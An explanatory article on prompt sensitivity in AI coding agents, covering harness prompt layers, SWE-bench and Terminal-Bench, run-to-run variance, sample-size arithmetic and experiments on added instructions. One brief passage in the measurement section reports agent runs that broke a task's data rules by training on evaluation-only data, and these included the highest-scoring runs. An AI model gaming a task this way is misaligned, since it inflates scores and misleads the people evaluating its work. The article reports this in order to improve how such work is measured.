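# Prompt sensitivity in AI coding agents, and whether automatic prompts or human involvement reduce it

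## What a coding agent is told, and how it can depend on it

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run commands until it finishes a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A person types a request in ordinary language, often just a complaint about a bug, and the agent returns a change to the code. The language model itself only takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. A change in the prompt can therefore change the agent's behaviour or its chance of success even when the task stays the same, which researchers call prompt sensitivity.

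Earlier code models gave a single response to a single prompt, and a programmer did the rest. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents shift the developer's job from writing code to defining the task, supervising the work and reviewing the result. If only one way of defining the task works, the developer has to guess it. Builders and users of coding agents want an agent that does equally well however a competent user phrases the task. Some have tried to achieve this with programs that search for better prompts or with teams of agents that divide the work, and others by keeping a person more closely involved.

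### One small bug fix

Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks new usernames against a regular expression, a pattern the text must match. The pattern used to end in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final newline, so a username followed by a line break passed the check. Someone reported this under the title "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix, which changes two lines of one file to replace the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text.

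Suppose a user gives a coding agent that title as the request. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and record of earlier steps. It puts the request at the end of a much longer prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model doesn't run the tool itself. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

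For the Django bug, the first tool call would probably be a search for `UsernameValidator`. The search returns file paths, and the next call opens `validators.py`. The prompt now contains the two faulty lines, and the model can produce an edit. Another call runs Django's tests. If a test fails, its error message is added to the prompt, and the next output may be a second edit. If all the tests pass, the model produces a closing message with no tool call, and the loop stops. The user gets a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, here two of each. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls, edits and tests in one run is called a trajectory.

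Anthropic gives a similar example in its documentation for Claude Code. The model is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and reruns the tests, then reports that they pass. This takes four passes through the loop, while a larger job can chain dozens of tool calls. The loop needs little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose main loop is 18 lines of Python. Ark's standing instructions to the model are 33 lines, nearly all in English.

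A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send the history again each time. Codex adds each step to the end of the old prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. Ark resends only the four latest steps, plus a summary of the files and searches it already has. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. When the prompt nears that limit, Codex and Claude Code replace the older history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts with every request.

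### What the model receives, and who writes it

The user in the Django example wrote six words. The model received them with several other layers of text before them, and each step added more text after them.

| Layer | What it holds | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's role, rules of work, form of the answer | The maker of the harness | The maker; in many harnesses also a developer or user, through settings |
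| Tool descriptions | The name, purpose and arguments of each tool | The maker of the harness, and the makers of any added tools | Whoever chooses which tools to connect |
| Notes from the harness | Permissions, working directory, notices about changed files | The harness, from templates | The user, in part, through settings |
| Instruction file | Build and test commands, code style, project conventions | The project's developers, sometimes with an agent's help | Anyone with the right to change the repository |
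| Request | The task | The user | The user |
| Earlier steps | The model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results | The model, and the programs and files it calls up | Nobody directly, though the user can interrupt and the harness can shorten |

In Codex, the prompt starts with a system message whose content OpenAI's servers control. The tool definitions come next, followed by the instructions for the chosen model, the note on permissions, the instruction file, the working directory and finally the request. Each item has a role, and Bolin gives the roles' order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant.

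System prompts grow by trial and error. Valente's first version for Ark had 13 lines. The model sometimes produced patches for files it had never opened, so Valente added a line that forbids changing a file before reading it. Codex users can replace the whole system prompt with their own file. Developers who build on Claude Code can append to its system prompt or replace it, but replacing it does not remove all of Anthropic's text. Claude Code's rules for commits (saved changes with a message attached) are in the description of the tool that runs shell commands, so they reach the model whatever the system prompt contains. In a conflict Anthropic describes, a developer's prompt specifies commit messages with nothing after the main line, the harness specifies an extra line crediting a co-author, and the model receives both instructions for the same commit.

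The instruction file is the layer that a project's developers control. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, an open format for such files. A typical file gives the commands for installing the software and running its tests, along with a few style rules, such as using single quotes and no semicolons. Large projects may have many of these files. The one closest to the edited code takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, for which Anthropic lists several scopes, from a company-wide file that the IT department manages to files for a single project.

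The text that earlier steps add to the prompt comes from more than one author. When the model opens `validators.py`, the prompt then includes code and comments that Django's developers wrote for human readers, and the model's next output depends on them as much as on anything the user typed.

Hardly anyone sees all of this together. Claude Code adds reminders to the conversation that do not appear in the message stream a developer's program receives, and Anthropic tells developers who want to see them to log the raw requests. Without such a log, someone comparing two phrasings of a request cannot be sure that the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

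### The benchmarks and the score

Comparing prompts requires many tasks and an automatic way to check the results. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard source, with 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes with tests from the code change that closed the issue. At least one test fails on the old code and passes after the correct repair, and others usually check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model sees the issue and the code but not these tests. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks that costs less to run and emphasizes bug fixes.

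SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The Django bug is one of the 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified because faulty tests remained and models had been trained on the tasks and their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the Django patch when given only the task's identification number.

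Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built a harder successor with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions to create. In this form, Pro measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification much more than how it copes with a vague one. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, including some whose prompt omits or contradicts what the tests require.

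Terminal-Bench (2025) tests agents on command-line work, such as configuring networks or analysing data, rather than on GitHub issues. Each task has its own isolated environment, a solution that a person has checked, and tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of them because the instructions did not match the tests. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks in seven domains.

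The main score on all SWE-bench versions is the resolution rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's patch passes the task's tests. There is no partial credit. An agent that resolves 200 of the 500 Verified tasks has a resolution rate of 40%. If a new prompt raises the count to 225, the rate rises to 45%, a gain of 5 percentage points, although the agent now resolves 12.5% more tasks than before. A single task changes the rate by 0.2 points on Verified. On the 74 tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, it would change the pass rate by about 1.4 points, so a small gain there may come from only two or three tasks.

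### Wording, missing information and prompt dependency

People often use "prompt sensitivity" for three separate problems, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

An agent is sensitive to wording if its results change when the words change but the information does not. A user could report the Django bug as "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames" or as "UsernameValidator should reject usernames that end in a newline", and either sentence would give a programmer the same facts. If an agent repairs both faulty lines after reading one sentence but only one line after reading the other, the wording made the difference. If one sentence left out the name UsernameValidator, the pair would no longer isolate wording, because that name also leads a text search straight to the right file. Position can matter even when every word is the same. Anthropic notes that an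 instruction has slightly less influence on the model in a user message than in the system prompt.

Sensitivity to missing information is different from sensitivity to wording. In one SWE-bench Verified task, drawn from the Python mathematics library SymPy, the original change to the function `nthroot_mod` addressed three separate issues. The tests check all three, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Rewording the description would not have helped, because it left out those two issues.

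An agent can sometimes complete a task even when the description leaves something out. It can read the surrounding code, and in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI distinguished ambiguity that nearby code and project conventions resolve from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. A model may also fill a gap from memory. The tests for another Django task depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning attributed that parameter to a later version of Django. An agent can therefore look less sensitive to missing information on a benchmark that was in its model's training data than it would be on a company's private code.

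Prompt dependency is reliance on one particular prompt, so that performance falls when somebody replaces the prompt, the model or the harness. Ark's system prompt requires every answer to consist of a Thought, an Action and an Action Input. The harness rejects any other format, allows one correction and then stops. If a model can't keep to the format, a run can end in an error however well the user has described the bug. Valente first ran Ark on two smaller Qwen models, found them unsatisfactory, especially at following the format and producing reliable patches, and moved to OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. Valente's experience suggests prompt dependency but doesn't prove it, because the smaller models may also have been worse at programming. A cleaner test would run two models with two prompts each to see whether the prompt that suits one model hurts the other.

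Commercial harnesses include some of this dependency by design. Codex comes with instructions written for particular models, so switching models may also switch the system prompt, and a comparison of two models in Codex can also be a comparison of two prompts. Claude Code's system prompt is written for an agent that has a full set of tools and a person watching and steering it. The more a product differs from that setting, the more Anthropic advises its developers to write their own prompt, though it considers unattended coding jobs, such as fixing style errors overnight, close enough to keep the original.

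If an agent does equally well however a competent user phrases the task, its resolution rate should be the same, within the ordinary variation between runs, on every rewording that keeps the facts. The rate also has to be high, since an agent that fails every task is consistent too. The agent's behaviour should still change when the facts change. For example, if the user adds that existing accounts with a trailing newline must keep working, the two-line patch may no longer be the right one.

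## Measuring how much the prompt matters

A coding agent given the same prompt twice will often write two different patches, and sometimes only one passes the tests. Anyone who changes a prompt and sees a different score therefore has to work out how much of the difference would have appeared anyway. This requires an experiment that deliberately changes only the prompt.

### The procedure

The experimenter first holds everything except the prompt constant: the model version, the harness and its settings, the tasks, and the limits on time and steps. Every run begins from a fresh copy of the repository, so that nothing carries over from the last one. A hosted model can still change without notice. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) pinned agent versions and model names but could not control the builds, load and routing on the provider's servers. So alternating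 the prompts within the same hours is safer than running the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Friday.

The next step is to write several versions of the prompt and check that they mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what has to stay constant across versions, including the task, the content, the answer format and the scoring method. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on reworded and misspelt questions, mostly multiple-choice ones. They accepted a change if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three expert annotators also read samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed question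 kept all the crucial information.

Coding tasks make this check harder, because many patches can be correct. One option is to show each version of the prompt to a programmer who has not seen the others and ask what a correct patch must do. For the Django username bug, the prompt "Replace the dollar sign in UsernameValidator with `\Z`" would fail the check, because it states the repair.

The experimenter then runs every version of the prompt several times on every task and compares the versions task by task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better if both took the same exam. With two prompts, only the tasks that the agent solves with one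 and fails with the other affect the difference in scores.

The analysis also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If there are no real effects, ten independent tests at the 5% level still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A common remedy is Holm's method, which adjusts each test's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used it when they tested whether changing the model helped some harnesses more than others. The difference in benefit between Hermes and OpenCode was just significant on its own, but after correction for three comparisons its p-value was 0.095, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The problem is much worse when a prompt optimiser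 tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the best.

### How much identical runs differ

The largest measurement of how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two temperatures, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next token, which is a word or piece of a word.) The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% in the same harness. A developer who ran it once before and once after a prompt change that had no effect could therefore have reported a gain of five points.

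Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable token, did not make runs identical. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's `Paginator` class iterable, and the first 93 tokens were the same in both. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. In one harness, it lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

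An average score also doesn't show how reliable the agent is on each task. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, resolved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would resolve 76.2% of the tasks at least once, but only 49.1% all five times.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. They built 242 tasks from developers' real conversations with coding agents and ran 12 combinations of model and harness three times on each one. In 22.8% of cases, the three runs of one combination on one task did not all end the same way, which means that two runs with the same setup would end differently about 15.2% of the time.

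Newer models' scores are not always more consistent between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of evolving web applications, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. With only three runs per model, these are rough estimates. Scores on single tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software rather than code, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started from the same state both times.

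Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task, in which an agent had to improve the predictions of a working program that forecasts flight delays. They ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. They estimate that each side of a comparison needs roughly 16 × sd² / gap² runs, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to detect. By that rule, distinguishing the best harness from the worst on one of the models would take about 113 runs each. Differences between two wordings of a prompt may well be smaller than differences between two harnesses.

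### Splitting the spread into task, prompt and chance

Suppose every outcome is 1 for a resolved task and 0 for a failure. Let p_ij be the probability that the agent resolves task i when it gets prompt j, and let p_i be the average of p_ij over all the prompts. The variance of the outcomes then splits into three parts:

```
Var(outcome) = Var_i(p_i)  +  E_i[ Var_j(p_ij) ]  +  E_ij[ p_ij (1 − p_ij) ]
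               task           prompt                 chance
```

E is an average and Var a variance, taken over the tasks i or the prompts j. The first part is large when some tasks are much harder than others. The second is large when the same task is easier under one prompt than under another. The third is the variation between identical runs, and it is zero only if every task always succeeds or always fails under a given prompt. The formula applies the law of total variance twice, while Wang applies it once, to separate the difficulty of the questions from the randomness of the answers.

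Suppose an agent resolves a task 80% of the time with half of the wordings and 60% of the time with the other half. Most developers would call that a serious prompt effect, but the variance due to the prompt is only 0.01, while the variance due to chance is 0.20 (the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.4). An experimenter who runs each wording only once cannot separate the two, and the whole 0.21 may look like prompt sensitivity.

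Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models, and more than a quarter in the commercial models, to changes in the prompt. They call these figures upper bounds because they ran each version of a question only once, so the figures may include variation due to chance. For coding agents, chance alone can account for that much. DeepSWE-preview resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs using the same prompt. If the tasks vary independently, chance accounts for roughly half of the total variance in task outcomes.

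Repeated runs make it possible to separate the prompt's effect from chance, but they don't remove chance completely. With five runs per wording, the average for each wording still has a fifth of the chance variance of a single run. In the example that is 0.04, four times the variance due to the prompt, so the analyst has to subtract it from the variance between the averages before reporting the prompt's share.

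The prompt can have a large effect without changing the resolution rate. If rewording the prompt makes an agent solve 20 new tasks but fail 20 that it solved before, the rate stays the same even though the outcome changed on 40 tasks. Detecting these changes requires comparing the results task by task.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an agent resolves about 50% of its tasks, and its developers want to know whether a new prompt lowers that by 3 points. This is a realistic size to worry about, since Anthropic once missed a 3% drop after changing its standing instructions. By the usual convention, the test should have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real drop of this size four times out of five, and it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. The number of tasks per prompt is then about

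```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²
```

where d is the drop, here 0.03, and v is the variance of the difference between the two prompts' outcomes on one task. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% level and the 80% power.

If the two sets of runs are independent, each outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so v is 0.50 and the test needs about 4,360 tasks per prompt. If both prompts are tested on the same tasks and the outcome differs between prompts on 10% of them, v is about 0.10 and about 870 tasks are enough. But 10% is a low estimate, since Lu and colleagues saw outcomes change on about 15.2% of tasks even between identical runs. The median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points on 500 tasks, implies about 22.5%.

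| Design | Tasks that change outcome | Tasks needed per prompt | Chance of detecting a 3-point drop with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | does not apply | 4,360 | 16% |
| Same tasks | 10% | 870 | 56% |
| Same tasks | 15.2% | 1,330 | 41% |
| Same tasks | 22.5% | 1,960 | 29% |

Five hundred tasks are too few to reliably detect a 3-point drop, which is a net loss of 15 tasks. If 10% of the tasks change outcome, 50 tasks are gained or lost, and chance alone shifts the balance between gains and losses by about 7 tasks either way. The result becomes significant at a net loss of about 14 tasks. The expected loss is barely above that threshold, so the test misses the drop almost half the time. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, it would miss the drop more than 60% of the time.

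Small tests also overestimate the drops they detect. With 500 tasks, 22.5% of which change outcome, a measured drop must be about 4.2 points or more to be statistically significant. If the true drop is 3 points, every significant drop will overstate it.

More runs can partly make up for having too few tasks. If all the changes in outcome are due to chance, running each prompt four times on the same 500 tasks is about as informative as running it once on 2,000 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* likewise calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about four runs per prompt at the median variation. Wang shows the benefit on SWE-bench Verified by comparing two versions of a model in training. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, which is not statistically significant, but 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

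But reruns reduce only the uncertainty from chance differences between runs. They can show that a prompt is worse on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would be worse on another 500. Wang criticises benchmark makers who calculate their error bars from reruns alone. The number of tokens needed also limits reruns. Running two prompts four times each on 500 tasks takes 4,000 runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) gives an average of around 4 million tokens per task for SWE-bench Verified, which would bring the total to around 16 billion tokens.

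### What to record besides success

A change can affect how an agent works without affecting its success rate, so measuring only the success rate can miss it. Trivedi and Schmitt showed this by changing the code instead of the prompt. They made a clean and a messy version of six repositories and ran Claude Code ten times on each version for 33 tasks. The agent passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3%) as on messy code (92.1%), but on clean code it used about 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

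Their list of measurements also suits prompt experiments. It covers the tokens the model reads and writes, the number of turns, how long the agent explores before its first edit, the files it opens, the files it returns to after editing them, and the lines it changes. These numbers also vary between identical runs. Across ten runs of the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, and on one task the counts ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a cost difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

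Evaluators also need to examine the patch itself. An agent could fix the Django bug in two lines and also reformat the rest of `validators.py`. The tests would pass, but a reviewer would have to read every changed line. A script can easily count changed lines and files. To count unrequested edits, a person has to compare a sample of patches with the request, because a correct fix may change files that the reference solution doesn't.

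Studies should also record rule-breaking, for a similar reason. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 repeated runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. If a study recorded only scores, a prompt that made such runs more common would look like an improvement.

### A paraphrase test with a surprising rerun

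In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models folders of public-service records, such as the files for a city's participatory budget, and very open instructions like "Do what you want." The agents could read and write files and run Python, but they were not doing coding tasks, so the results don't measure the prompt sensitivity of coding agents. The experiment is still useful here because it included both reworded prompts and a rerun of the unchanged prompt.

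Under the original instruction in the city-budget scenario, the small model Llama-3.1-8B produced work (wrote something or set itself a task) in 53% of its runs. The rate was 80% with the instruction "It is entirely up to you what you do." and 100% with "Do whatever you would like to do." These increases can't be attributed to the rewording, because the rate also rose to 100% when Kozachek and Srivastava ran the original instruction a second time.

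Each batch of the original prompt had only 15 runs, so some difference between batches was likely. But if the model had stayed the same, all seven failures would have fallen in the first batch less than 1% of the time. The hosted model may have changed between batches, although Llama also had the largest jump of the ten models, and the largest of ten jumps will often look unusual by chance.

Comparing a prompt with itself in this way is a good check on any prompt experiment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych (2018) took one score from each of two identical systems and tested whether the difference was significant. Up to 26% of these comparisons showed a significant difference, although the threshold should have allowed only 5%.

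The same data offer better evidence that wording matters. Kozachek and Srivastava tried two rewordings of "You have no assigned task." in all four scenarios, running each ten times per scenario. Llama produced work in 17 of 40 runs after "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 after "There is currently no task for you to complete." The second wording had the higher rate in every scenario. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since the pair stands out among several in the table. The two rewordings of "Do what you want." differed much less, with 38 and 35 of 40. A new test of the first pair would show whether its difference is real.

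Testing only one paraphrase can be as misleading as running a prompt only once. With the original prompt in the education scenario, 60% of the runs of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced a statement that the model needed an instruction. One rewording lowered that to 0%, and the other raised it to 100%.

The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points on average when a language model paraphrased the questions, but 6.5 points under the most damaging of the word-level changes, which include typos and extra spaces. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases may make questions easier because they standardise the language. Tests that use model-written paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much hurried human wording hurts performance.

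The hardest mistake to notice is rewording a prompt in a way that also changes its information, such as adding a file name or an error message while making a request politer. Experimenters can avoid this by changing style and information in separate steps, as *RealSWE* (2026) does with requests to coding agents.

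## How an instruction acts over many steps

A model that answers a multiple-choice question gets one prompt and produces one output, so a change of wording has only one chance to do harm. A coding agent calls its model dozens of times for a single task, and each output becomes part of the next prompt:

```
prompt at step t  =  standing instructions + request
                     + output 1 + result 1 + … + output t−1 + result t−1
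```

The request affects step t both directly, because its words are still in the prompt, and indirectly, because it influenced the earlier outputs that are also in the prompt. With the Django username bug, a request that names `UsernameValidator` will probably lead the agent to `validators.py`. If the request is "signup accepts bad usernames", the agent may search for "signup" and open the registration form. A few steps later, the two prompts contain different code, and each next edit builds on the code in its own prompt.

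Small differences can send two runs in different directions. The two runs on Django's `Paginator` class diverged at a single choice about where to search, and only one solved the task. Their prompts were identical, so the difference was due to chance, but rewording a prompt can change the same kind of choice. When several agents work together, one agent's output, including any errors, also becomes part of the others' prompts.

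As an agent works, the request soon becomes a very small share of its input. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* that the request accounted for less than 5% of the input in PI.DEV, a small harness with four tools, and less than 1% in Claude Code, whose system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,000 to 20,000 tokens. The request's own length therefore adds almost nothing to the total tokens used, but the work it leads the agent to do can add a great deal.

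### Compounding errors and repairs

If an agent has probability p of making an unrepaired error at each step, and one such error fails the task, it succeeds over n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the agent would complete a 45-step task about 64% of the time. If a different wording of the instruction raises p to 2%, success falls to about 40%. On a single-step task, the same change would lower success from 99% to 98%, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

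Forty-five steps is a realistic length for a run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44 steps. The difference in success rate between the two wordings would be largest at about 69 steps, at 50% versus 25%. In much longer runs, both would usually fail.

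The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the wording doesn't change the number of steps. Real runs break all three. For example, opening a file is safer than editing one, and misreading a sentence once at the start harms the run once, not at each of the 45 steps.

Risk also differs greatly between tasks. If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5% chance of success on every task, it would resolve only about 10% of them in all five attempts, far below the estimated 49.1%. So on many tasks the agent must hardly ever make a fatal error, and doubling a risk close to zero changes little. On tasks that the agent never solves, a worse wording can't lower the score. A drop from 64% to 40% is possible on a task of medium difficulty, but the average over a benchmark would fall by less.

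When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer than failed ones on 63% of tasks, with an average of 44.0 steps against 39.6. This suggests that additional steps do more than add risk, and some were presumably spent finding and repairing errors. For each of the 19 agents taken separately, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, but that comparison does not separate the effect of run length from that of task difficulty. Hard tasks make runs longer whether or not the agent succeeds.

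The calculation can also include repair. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors the agent later repairs, then p = e × (1 − r). The table shows the effect over 45 steps of a worse wording that doubles e from 1% to 2%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success if e = 1% | Success if e = 2% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 40.3% | 23.3 |
| 50% | 79.8% | 63.6% | 16.2 |
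| 80% | 91.4% | 83.5% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 2.2 |

A coding agent finds its own errors mainly by running tests. When it does, the loop that carries an error into later steps also carries the evidence needed to repair it. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent running Kimi-K2 looked through the code and, after several failed edits and tests, got a passing test. The agent running GPT-4 edited the code in its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end.

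The wording of an instruction can also change how many of its own errors an agent repairs. An agent that errs in 5% of its steps and repairs 80% of those errors leaves an error unrepaired in 1% of its steps. If another wording leads it to test less and repair only 60%, that figure rises to 2%, even though the agent makes no more mistakes. Its chance of success over 45 steps then drops from 64% to 40%.

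Tests help an agent fix only the errors they detect. Twelve of the SWE-bench Verified tasks needed no more than ten changed lines in one file, yet all 19 agents failed them. When Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' runs, they found that the agent had located the right file every time. In ten of the tasks, it had misjudged where to make the change or how much to change. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent changed the display code in four files, while the correct fix changes three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agents' patches passed the tests they had written themselves, so rerunning those tests would not have exposed the mistake.

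### Instructions that add work without adding success

Weinberger and Hozez ran the most detailed experiment on how single sentences change an agent's work. Both work for PointFive, a cloud-cost company with a commercial interest in finding waste, but they fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before looking at any results and published their code and data.

The experiment tested 18 versions of a prompt on 24 small tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, producing 4,644 valid runs. Six large open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 worked in PI.DEV and Claude Code. In one task, a shop's `apply_discount` function returned the discount instead of the reduced price. The basic prompt described the bug, named the file to change, gave the criteria and the test command, and ended with an instruction to stop when the tests passed. Most of the main versions kept all this and added a sentence or two. Hidden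 tests checked the results, and the two researchers repeated the most wasteful versions on eight held-out tasks.

They compared the number of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes for itself before it acts) with the model's usual number on the same task.

| Added instruction | Reasoning compared with the basic prompt | Other changes in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times | The agent works out and drops about three approaches |
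| Think very deeply and verify the reasoning at every step | 1.6 to 2.2 times | No more hypotheses, hardly any more evidence |
| Be certain beyond any doubt and re-verify | 1.3 to 1.9 times | About two more tool calls after the tests have passed |
| Make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the criteria pass | 0.5 to 1.2 times | None on clearly specified tasks |
| The same requirements again, in other words | About the same | None |

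The restatement made the prompt longer without changing the work, so length can't explain the other rows. The additions in those rows request a different way of working on the same bug and repair, so they are not paraphrases, and a model that complies is doing what the user asked. To test wording alone, Weinberger and Hozez wrote four paraphrases of each of three instructions: those for several approaches, deep thinking and certainty. All of them increased reasoning on all three models tested, but the size of the effect varied, from 3.0 times for a concise request for several approaches to 6.7 times for a wordy one. The content of the instruction determined what kind of additional work the agent did, and the phrasing changed the amount by roughly a factor of two.

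Working out several approaches did not make the agents more successful. They succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the basic prompt and 95.2% with the added instruction. In the matched comparisons where the two prompts differed, the basic prompt did better in 26 and the longer one in 13, a difference just short of statistical significance. On the combinations of task and model that looked hardest, the added instruction showed a gain of only 0.4 points in separate runs. The initial gain was 4.8 points, but those combinations had looked hard partly because the basic prompt had been unlucky on them.

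These tasks leave little room for improvement because agents already solved nearly all of them. Each involved fewer than four files, and almost none required a choice between software designs, where comparing approaches would be most likely to help. Weinberger and Hozez tested harder tasks, 25 from SWE-bench Verified, and changed the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, but not the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 12 tasks at low effort and 19 at high effort, while Claude Opus 5 went only from 17 to 18. Chance also affected these results, since six of the ten tasks whose outcome had differed between settings succeeded at both settings in a rerun. A developer can't assume from the small tasks that more reasoning is always wasted.

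The instruction to be certain can affect an agent repeatedly because it is still in the prompt each time the model could stop. No test result can rule out every possible fault, so another check is always a plausible next step. In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times. In Claude Code, the instruction made Sonnet 5 produce about four times as much output, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 8.6 times. Weinberger and Hozez recommend replacing demands for certainty with a stopping rule that tells the agent to run the relevant tests after the last edit and rerun them only after a new change or a failure.

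A prompt that named the wrong part of the project as the likely cause also increased the agents' reasoning, to 2.6 times the usual amount, because they had to investigate the hint. A paragraph of irrelevant office politics, which they could ignore, had almost no effect.

#### When stopping early goes wrong

The instruction to work efficiently looks like the safest in the table. It told the agent to start with the failing test, inspect further files only when evidence required it, and stop as soon as the criteria were met. It did no harm on clearly specified tasks, and it halved the amount of reasoning one model, GLM-5.2, did.

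In a follow-up, Weinberger and Hozez included a task with an ambiguous description, which a requirements file in the repository clarified. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in 3 of 5 runs with the efficiency instruction and in none of 5 with the basic prompt. In the failed runs, the agent passed the visible tests and stopped without opening the requirements file.

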